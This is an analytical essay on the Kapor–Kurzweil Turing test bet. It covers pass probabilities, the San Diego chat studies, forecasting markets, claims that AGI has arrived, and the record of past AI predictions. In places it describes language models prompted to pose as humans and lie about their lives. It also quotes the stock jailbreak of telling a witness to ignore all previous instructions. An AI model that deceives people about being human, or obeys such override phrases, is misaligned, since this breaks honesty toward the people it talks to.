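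If a computer imitated humans perfectly, its conversation would give the judges no clue, and they would rank the four candidates at random. The computer is sure to pass the ranking test if at least two of the three judges put it in their top two. Its median rank is then 3 or 4, and at most one foil can have a higher median, because a median of 4 takes two of the three available 4s. Each judge has a 50% chance of putting the computer in the top two, so the chance that at least two do is also 50%. The computer can also pass with a median of 2 if enough of the foils rank low, which adds a 1/16 chance. The total is 9/16, or about 56%.

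Having to fool the judges as well may not reduce that figure. If each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine and the others human, the perfect imitator passes the human-or-machine test 84% of the time. It fails only when at least two judges rank it last, and then it fails the ranking test too, so its chance of passing both is still 56%. If the judges instead decide who is human by coin tosses unrelated to their rankings, that chance falls to 28%.

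A machine that is exactly as convincing as a person can therefore easily fail a trial. To pass reliably, it has to seem more human than the typical foil. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of ranking it in the top two, it passes the ranking test at least 97% of the time. Outdoing the typical foil might be easier than it sounds, since some people are awkward or dull in a text chat, but the difficulty depends a lot on whom the committee recruits.

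### What the rules leave open

Kapor and Kurzweil required at least three trials in a session but didn't specify how many the computer has to pass. Their definition of passing refers to one set of verdicts and rankings, so Kurzweil could argue that a single successful trial is enough. Kapor could answer that requiring three trials would make little sense if two failures didn't count. The table gives the computer's chance of passing a three-trial session under each interpretation, assuming the trials are independent.

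| Chance of passing each trial | At least one pass | At least two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 56% (the perfect imitator) | 92% | 59% | 18% |
| 78% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

For a perfect imitator, this choice could matter more than anything the machine does. Repeated attempts make the one-pass interpretation even more generous. A fairly poor machine with a 10% chance of passing each trial would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in a session, and a 61% chance over three sessions. Both figures would be lower if any judge could easily spot its flaws, because it would then tend to fail every trial. Kapor and Kurzweil also didn't settle whether each trial needs new judges. Judges who met the same computer again would know better what to look for.

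The committee must choose the judges by its "best judgment", but the judges don't have to know anything about AI. In their essays, Kapor assumes a smart judge determined to expose the machine, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one. A linguist who studies chatbots and a friendly volunteer who has never used one could reach very different verdicts. Each man controls one seat on the committee, so the third member is likely to decide who the judges are. The committee also writes the detailed instructions for judges and foils, and decides how to break its own deadlocks.

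While both men are available, only they can change the general rules, and they have to agree. If either is unavailable, the committee can change them. A change is allowed only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. People could easily disagree about the last condition. If a machine seemed likely to pass by using tricks, Kapor's side could propose tougher questioning, arguing that the test no longer measured intelligence. Kurzweil could block the proposal, but a committee acting in his absence might accept it.

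The bet could end without a test, because Long Bets treats it as settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the Long Now Foundation decides. Kurzweil already passed up one chance to claim victory, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman drew publicity in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims.

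If Kapor doesn't concede, somebody will have to organise a session. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call one and provide the computer. A committee member who does so before the final session in 2029 must also find the money, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions if they become a burden. Kapor and Kurzweil mention a final session in 2029 but don't make anyone responsible for calling or paying for it. Kurzweil has the most reason to make sure it happens, because Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of the year, even if nobody has tested one.

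## Has a machine already passed, and would that be AGI?

Language models have passed short versions of the Turing test, in which ordinary people chat with a machine and a person for a few minutes and then decide which is the human. Nobody appears to have put a current model through the two-hour interviews that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on. The models that passed the short tests are older than the one that some industry leaders now call AGI.

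### Experiments on language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a public online Turing test, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Participants chatted with one partner and said whether it was a person or a machine. They took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and correctly identified real people in only 66%. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a person in 22%.

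*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results released in 2025) used a design closer to Turing's. An interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chooses which is human. This should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

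The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, for a total of 1,023 games. In a later study, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

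| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
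| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in 73% of its games. The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the model was still told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but its win rate fell to 36%.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, which is a lenient rule for a small sample. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, and its true rate could easily have been 40%. GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this rule, because it did significantly better than 50% in both groups. The researchers also included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine, and the interrogators did.

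The persona doesn't seem a good reason to dismiss the result either. Every chatbot follows instructions that somebody wrote, and the wager's rules let the computer use almost any technology and lie about its life. But the persona does affect what the result shows about the machine, because a person had to work out what would make it seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what it takes to do so.

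Other researchers have also run short tests. In an online game, "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a test in Finland that 36 people completed in May 2026. In each round, a judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and guessed which was which.

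### What the interrogators asked

Kapor argued that a judge could expose a machine by asking about the experience of living in a body. The San Diego results count against this argument, at least for short chats. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, and suggest that models can answer them easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But the five-minute games typically ran to only eight messages, about four from each side, which left little room to follow up a plausible answer with a harder question.

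Most interrogators made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing illustrated with a question about chess. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

### How far this is from the wager

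| | Kapor–Kurzweil wager | San Diego tests | Finnish test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses | One question at a time |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Undergraduates and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's participant database |
| Human foils per machine | Three | One | One |
| Verdict | Human or machine for each candidate, then a ranking of all four | Choice of which witness is human | Choice of which respondent is human |
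| Measures against cheating | No implants or outside computers for judges or foils | Participants played online | Participants played remotely |

The ranking is probably the least important difference. If GPT-5's 59% carried over to the wager and its comparisons with the three foils were independent, a judge would put it in the top two about 64% of the time. It would then pass the ranking test at least 70% of the time. At GPT-4.5's 73%, a machine would pass at least 91% of the time. The main uncertainty is whether those rates would hold with longer interviews and better judges.

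Cheating could have helped or hurt the machines in the short tests. A human witness who pasted in a chatbot's answers would make it easy for the machine to win, while an interrogator who used detection software would make it harder. The wager bans both, but somebody would have to supervise the human foils and judges to enforce the ban.

Time looks much more important. Even in the 15-minute games, interrogators divided their attention between two conversations, so each witness got the equivalent of seven and a half minutes. The wager gives each candidate two hours, 16 times as much. Jones and Bergen call five minutes the conventional length and attribute it to Turing, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his five-minute figure comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing.

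A machine that rarely makes mistakes can pass a short test and still fail a long one. Suppose a judge has a fixed 5% chance of detecting the machine in any five-minute period. A two-hour interview contains 24 such periods, so the machine has only a 0.95²⁴, or 29%, chance of reaching the end undetected. Under the wager's rules, it must get past at least two of the three judges.

| Chance of exposure in each five minutes | Chance of surviving two hours with one judge | Chance of surviving with at least two of three judges |
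|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 88% |
| 2% | 62% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 21% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |

It would be hard to distinguish the first row from the third with a few hundred five-minute games. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of time, since a judge who hasn't thought of a good question in the first hour may not think of one in the second. But it also leaves out tests that are possible in two hours, such as returning to an earlier story to check the details, or teaching the candidate a made-up game and seeing whether it improves with practice. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that brief exchanges hide weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning.

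There is little evidence on whether extra time helps interrogators. LLaMa took part in both the five-minute and the 15-minute studies with the same kind of participants, and its rate fell from 65% to 56%. That drop could be chance, since a simple comparison of the two samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.11. Within the five-minute studies, interrogators also did better against LLaMa in longer games. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.5's earlier 76%, but that may be because the models differ, not because the games were ten minutes longer. Both models in the longer study still passed, which is the best evidence that the original result didn't depend on rushing people, though it is weak evidence about games longer than 15 minutes.

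The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people detect language models. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about the models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them. In the newer studies, neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often consistently helped. But these were self-reports, and using a chatbot every day doesn't necessarily teach someone how to detect one. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers whatever strategy they used, possibly because they could ask fellow students about slang and lunch spots on campus. The wager removes some of that advantage, since the judges should not know the foils.

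*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal for finding out directly. Researchers would first identify the people who are best at telling humans from machines, then have only those people judge the bots. With two-hour interviews, this would be a more informative rehearsal for the wager than another thousand short games, but each trial would require 24 hours of interviews.

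### What forecasters think of Kurzweil's chances

Neither bettor nor the Long Now Foundation appears to have called a session. According to notes on the podcast *Ray Kurzweil Q&A* (2024), Kurzweil said in January 2024 that people had at first thought his 2029 date for the Turing test was crazy, but that it now matched the consensus.

Forecasters lean his way, but by very different margins:

| Date | Site | Chance that Kurzweil's side wins |
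|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | Manifold | 60% |
| 19 September 2025 | Metaculus | 85% |
| 30 October 2025 | Metaculus | 85% |
| 24 November 2025 | Manifold, two separate markets | 52% and 55% |
| 10 June 2026 | Manifold | 54% |

The Metaculus figures come from Barnett's question. The July figure comes from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, and the two November figures appear among the related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Manifold's June 2026 price comes from a market with 985 traders. The two sites' figures from October and November 2025 are less than a month apart, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between them.

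The gap between the forecasts might come from differences in what people think they are forecasting. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, and no other Turing test counts. Even if a capable machine exists, either someone has to hold the session and the machine has to pass, or Kapor has to concede. If Manifold's traders agreed that there was an 85% chance of a capable machine, but thought such a machine had only a 64% chance of leading to an official win, they would arrive at 54%. Barnett's question also asks about the wager's test, but some of his forecasters may have answered mainly based on what they think machines will be able to do.

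One trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* doubts that anyone has planned a test and thinks a concession is the most likely way to settle the matter. Another argues that no developer will train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The San Diego results weaken the second argument, because commercial models played a human convincingly when a prompt told them to. Keeping up the lie for two hours against judges who try jailbreaks would be harder, though, and a company that trains its models to be honest might not want to help.

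The crowds may also disagree about the machines themselves. In October 2025 the median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test on Metaculus (2022) was 10 May 2029. The full forecast implies a chance of roughly 54% by the end of 2029, almost exactly Manifold's price for the wager. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that the 85% forecast is for a fairly lenient session. If the committee picks skilled and hostile judges, a figure closer to Manifold's seems more reasonable.

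### What a pass would show

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence alone no longer makes a machine seem human. Their experiments suggest that, in short chats, the test mostly detects something other than the general intelligence Kurzweil expects it to detect. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase. Some of the most accurate verdicts identified a participant as human because they didn't know something. A machine that answers every question correctly gives itself away, so a very capable one has to pretend to be less capable.

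They don't think the models passed by tricks alone. To win half its games against real people, a machine has to seem more human than a typical person does, and slang by itself may not be enough. Longer interviews would also give judges more chances to test reasoning and knowledge, which Kurzweil assumes they will do. His claim is therefore stronger for the wager's test than for the short ones, though even in the wager's test it depends on what the judges ask.

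### The claims that AGI has arrived

None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the recent claims. After OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected both statements and noted that neither man gave a definition or a test.

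Both had been a little more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reported that Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, if it meant an AI agent able to create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A system that couldn't do the cognitive work of running a company would not meet Kurzweil's definition if educated people can do that work, so Huang's claim could be true without supporting Kurzweil's.

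The AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on the subject, compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, uses to connect any model to the games, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, since the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

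Astra's other scores are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to compare these scores with human ability without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. Still, with these scores, Astra doesn't obviously meet Brockman's earlier description of AGI as able to do almost any task at a computer.

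For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. Borrowing results from other models is risky, as the Society's discussion of a mathematical proof illustrates. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A different, more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped check it. Adding up the achievements of several systems doesn't show that any one of them is general, which is why Metaculus requires a "unified" system in its AGI question.

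Brockman's two statements also show that he gives little weight to passing a short Turing test. He said that AGI was still 20 to 30% away after OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which later passed the 15-minute version.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Other researchers treat the Turing test as evidence that AGI is here. Chen and colleagues argued this in *Nature* in 2026, according to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who replied in the same journal. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that the claim depends on weakening the definition of AGI. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of unfamiliar situations, which good scores on known tests don't establish. They add that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, and that Eugene Goostman fooled inexpert judges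 with superficial conversational cues.

Their objection to benchmarks is persuasive when a model does well on the test but fails on slightly different problems. They cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, then became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. A reliable doctor shouldn't behave like that, so these results are a good reason to deny that a model can do a doctor's work.

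Their second argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and the pigeons could then sort new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly. In the critics' AI example, language models often rated the reliability of news sources the same way people did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

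This example supports a narrower conclusion than the critics draw. The models and the people behaved differently when the evidence was poor, and a better test would have revealed this difference without anyone looking inside the model. The pigeons, too, would have failed almost any other task. Both cases are good arguments for testing more widely, but they don't show that a machine could pass every reasonable test and still lack general intelligence. Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, takes nearly the opposite view to the critics, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent.

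Kurzweil's prediction mostly doesn't depend on this philosophical dispute, because he defined AGI by what a system can do, whether or not it does it by "statistical approximation". Unreliability does count against him, because a system that fails unpredictably at ordinary work can't perform every cognitive task an educated human can. The critics' economic evidence bears on this, but all of it predates Astra. It consists of studies from 2023 and 2025, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Small gains could also reflect companies being slow to use a capable system.

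### A win without AGI, or AGI without a win

Kurzweil could win his bet with a machine that is far from AGI. LLaMa-3.1-405B did about as well as people in 15-minute tests, and hardly anyone would call it AGI. A developer trying to pass could give a model a detailed life story, train it to resist jailbreaks and rehearse it with human judges. If the committee then chose friendly judges and accepted one successful trial, the machine might pass yet be unable to do an accountant's job without supervision.

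AGI could also exist by the end of 2029 without Kurzweil winning the bet. Its developer might refuse to let it impersonate people, or nobody might pay for a session. The machine might seem too knowledgeable to be human, or fail by chance, as even a perfect imitator can. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI is here, this has already happened, since Kurzweil has not won.

Whether a Kurzweil win without AGI is more likely than AGI without a win depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that works reliably in every field, a win without AGI looks more likely, because imitating one person's conversation for two hours requires much less than doing everybody's job. The Metaculus crowds also expect a system to pass the wager's test before any system meets their AGI checklist. If AGI means only broad competence with serious gaps, as Brockman described it, AGI without a win is more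 likely, and the obstacles to a win are mostly organisational. A Kurzweil win would be modest evidence for AGI in the demanding sense. If Kapor won because nobody held a session, that would be no evidence against it.

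## How have earlier dated predictions about AI turned out?

Predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed have so far been too early, sometimes by decades. Forecasts of narrower achievements have a more mixed record, and several prominent ones have underestimated progress in recent years.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon delivered as a lecture in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. They also predicted that by then a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about forty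 years after the prediction.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) treats all the predictions in Simon and Newell's lecture as having a horizon of about ten years. However, their largest claim, that machines would handle every kind of problem people work on, had no specific date and was only for "a visible future".

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon expected machines to be capable of any work a man could do within twenty years. That year the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that someone would more probably than not build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. Simon was wrong, but Good was less clearly so, because he claimed only that the chance was above one half, and a forecaster who gives predictions a 55% chance should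 expect nearly half of them to fail.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine reported that Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later denied having said this, so the article is poor evidence of what he believed.

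The roboticist Hans Moravec used a method close to Kurzweil's. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for humanlike performance by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so that prediction doesn't come due until 2038.

Turing's prediction was off by less than most of these. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a machine would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen's participants took GPT-4 for a person in about half of their games in 2023, so a machine met this standard at most a couple of decades late.

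In April 2024, Elon Musk made a much shorter-term prediction, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him. Musk's wording is ambiguous, since machines already outperform people at some tasks, such as arithmetic. But if he meant that AI would surpass people at thinking in general, he was wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's Brockman still estimated that he was only "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI.

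### A study of 95 predictions

Famous predictions are a biased sample because people enjoy repeating the embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Two researchers had compiled the collection for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) by searching the literature.

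Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. If a forecaster had dated only partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years". AI Impacts notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that such interpretation could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same.

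The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding the seven beyond 2100. Of the 95 forecasters, 34 (36%) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, though most of the predictions fell outside that range.

Kurzweil doesn't fit the joke very well, since he has let his date approach instead of pushing it back.

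Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted were distributed much like those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala thought this meant that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones. But a prediction could fail only if its date had passed, which rules out most of the long waits and weakens the comparison. There were also no successful predictions to compare them with, since human-level AI didn't exist.

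Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, named by Long Bets co-founder Kevin Kelly. It holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the 55 had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (*r* = −0.017), whereas the law implies that older people should predict shorter waits.

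These results are evidence against the claim that people choose a date based on when they expect to die. They don't show that people avoid dates within their own lifetimes, because a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years expects to live to see it but would not be among the 12.

### How later work changed the findings

Armstrong and Sotala misread their spreadsheet when they concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reported the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The published data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or some other kind of argument. The same person could therefore appear on both sides of the comparison, as Kurzweil, Good and Moravec did. Armstrong and Sotala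 agreed that their conclusion was an error.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field. AI Impacts made a similar division and used predictions made since 2000 to calculate each group's median year by which human-level AI would more likely than not exist.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years (Armstrong) | Expected AI in more than 75 years (Armstrong) | Median year, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
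|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" in the last column. Still, AGI researchers gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right or which group is more accurate.

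AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and items that weren't about general AI. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. The median time between a prediction and its predicted date was 30 years. All six predictions made before 1980 had shorter gaps than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Apart from those six, predictions from before and after 2000 had similar gaps.

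Those six enthusiasts were not typical of their colleagues. The 63 respondents to a survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s were apparently more pessimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Most of them didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's data included the entire survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single enthusiast's.

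AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates for AI about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, possibly because someone who expects AI soon has a more exciting story to publish than someone who doesn't expect it for a century.

The early public statements support discounting predictions from people who volunteer an exciting date, but they give much less reason to discount the median answer of a survey. When Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he had come across the broader view that the field habitually over-hypes AI and that people should discount new forecasts accordingly.

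### Why Kurzweil scores himself at 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book has chapters on 2009 and 2019, which give him a longer record than most forecasters have. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", together 86% of the total. He rated 17 others partially correct and three wrong.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers judge the predictions and got a very different result. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers worked through them in random order, making 531 judgements. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. He divided the 2019 chapter's predictions into 105 statements, on which 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. The percentages for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.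 The categories in the table match only roughly because Kurzweil and the volunteers used different scales.

| Judgement | Kurzweil on 2009 | Volunteers on 2009 | Volunteers on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / true | 78% | 27% | 12% |
| Essentially correct / weakly true | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | not used | 11% | 10% |
| Partially correct / weakly false | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Wrong / false | 2% | 32% | 52% |

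A separate group of volunteers judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly, with 30% of judgements on the true side and 57% on the false side. That group didn't work in random order, so its result deserves less weight.

Partial credit raises Kurzweil's score for his own predictions from 78% to 86% and the volunteers' score from 27% to 42%, so it explains little of the gap. The volunteers judged about a third of the statements outright "false", so their figure reaches only 68% even if every other judgement counts as a success. Kurzweil admitted to three mistakes in 147 predictions.

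Most of the gap seems to come from how he reads his own wording. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing, among other things, music players clipped to blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct by including the printer and other devices on a person's desk and counting each processor core as a separate computer. A volunteer who took "embedded" and "computer" in their usual senses would reject both predictions.

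Kurzweil also grades the timing of his predictions generously. He predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009, but IBM's machine with that speed was not due to start operating until 2012. He defends near misses like this by explaining that the book made its predictions by decade. Yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78% of the predictions were right "exactly to the year". He had checked only whether each prediction was true by the end of 2009, and some could have become true years earlier.

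Some predictions are too unclear to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes his forecasts as hard to score, and a reader in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asks what his prediction about employees' own learning means.

The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Suppose a forecaster describes two inventions in four sentences each, and the last three sentences about each invention depend on the first. If only one invention appears, counting every sentence gives four right out of eight, or 50%. Counting the failed invention as a single prediction instead gives four out of five, or 80%. Kurzweil's list has 147 items and Armstrong's has 172, so they must have divided the text differently, but that doesn't show that Kurzweil divided it in his own favour.

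### How good is a score of 42%?

A percentage score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The volunteers rated Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019 as his most accurate for that year, but few people in 1999 would have bet against it. All of them rejected his prediction that phone calls would routinely include convincing three-dimensional images of the other person. A forecaster could score much higher than Kurzweil by making only safe predictions like the first. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, looked for systematic evidence on how well futurists do and reported on his blog Cold Takes that he had found little, mainly because their records are so hard to judge.

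Armstrong thinks that getting 30% to 42% right is respectable for predictions this specific, and that Kurzweil is a decent forecaster but a poor judge of his own accuracy. That seems fair. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Simon and Newell's earlier prediction of the same event was three decades too early.

Many of Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality. Some of his software predictions, such as practical speech recognition and machine translation, came true, though often later than he had said. Since AGI depends largely on software, his poor overall score for 2019 may slightly understate the chance that his 2029 prediction is right.

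His scoring method matters for that prediction too. In the 2010 review, he imagines a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would win the bet, but says he would still call his own vision of the future "essentially correct". The 86% is therefore weaker evidence for AGI by 2029 than it appears, because the same standard would accept 2033 as close enough.

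### Forecasts that were too slow

AGI predictions can't be shown to have been too pessimistic until AGI exists. A prediction of AGI by 1985 failed in 1985, but a prediction of 2100 can't yet be called too late. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford of having had bad AI timelines. If the complaint is that their dates were too late, nobody can yet confirm it by pointing to AGI. Predictions about narrower achievements give a fairer test, because people have been able to see when those achievements happened.

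In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Hut's estimate was more than five times too long, a proportionally larger error than Simon and Newell's about chess.

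Forecasters competing for prize money have made the same kind of mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest to forecast how well AI would do by the end of June 2022. The combined forecast was that the best system would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system scored about 50%. Forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to images altered to fool them.

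In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off than the specialists, despite their experience in forecasting.

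*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the Institute's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to take the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI less seriously, but we can't tell from it how far that date should move. An expert might underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that a system with those scores will be too unreliable to do most jobs.

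### How much this says about 2029

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of results, can turn the failures into rough odds. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With the 15 failures and no successes in Armstrong and Sotala's data, the chance that the next AGI prediction comes true would be 1/17, or about 6%.

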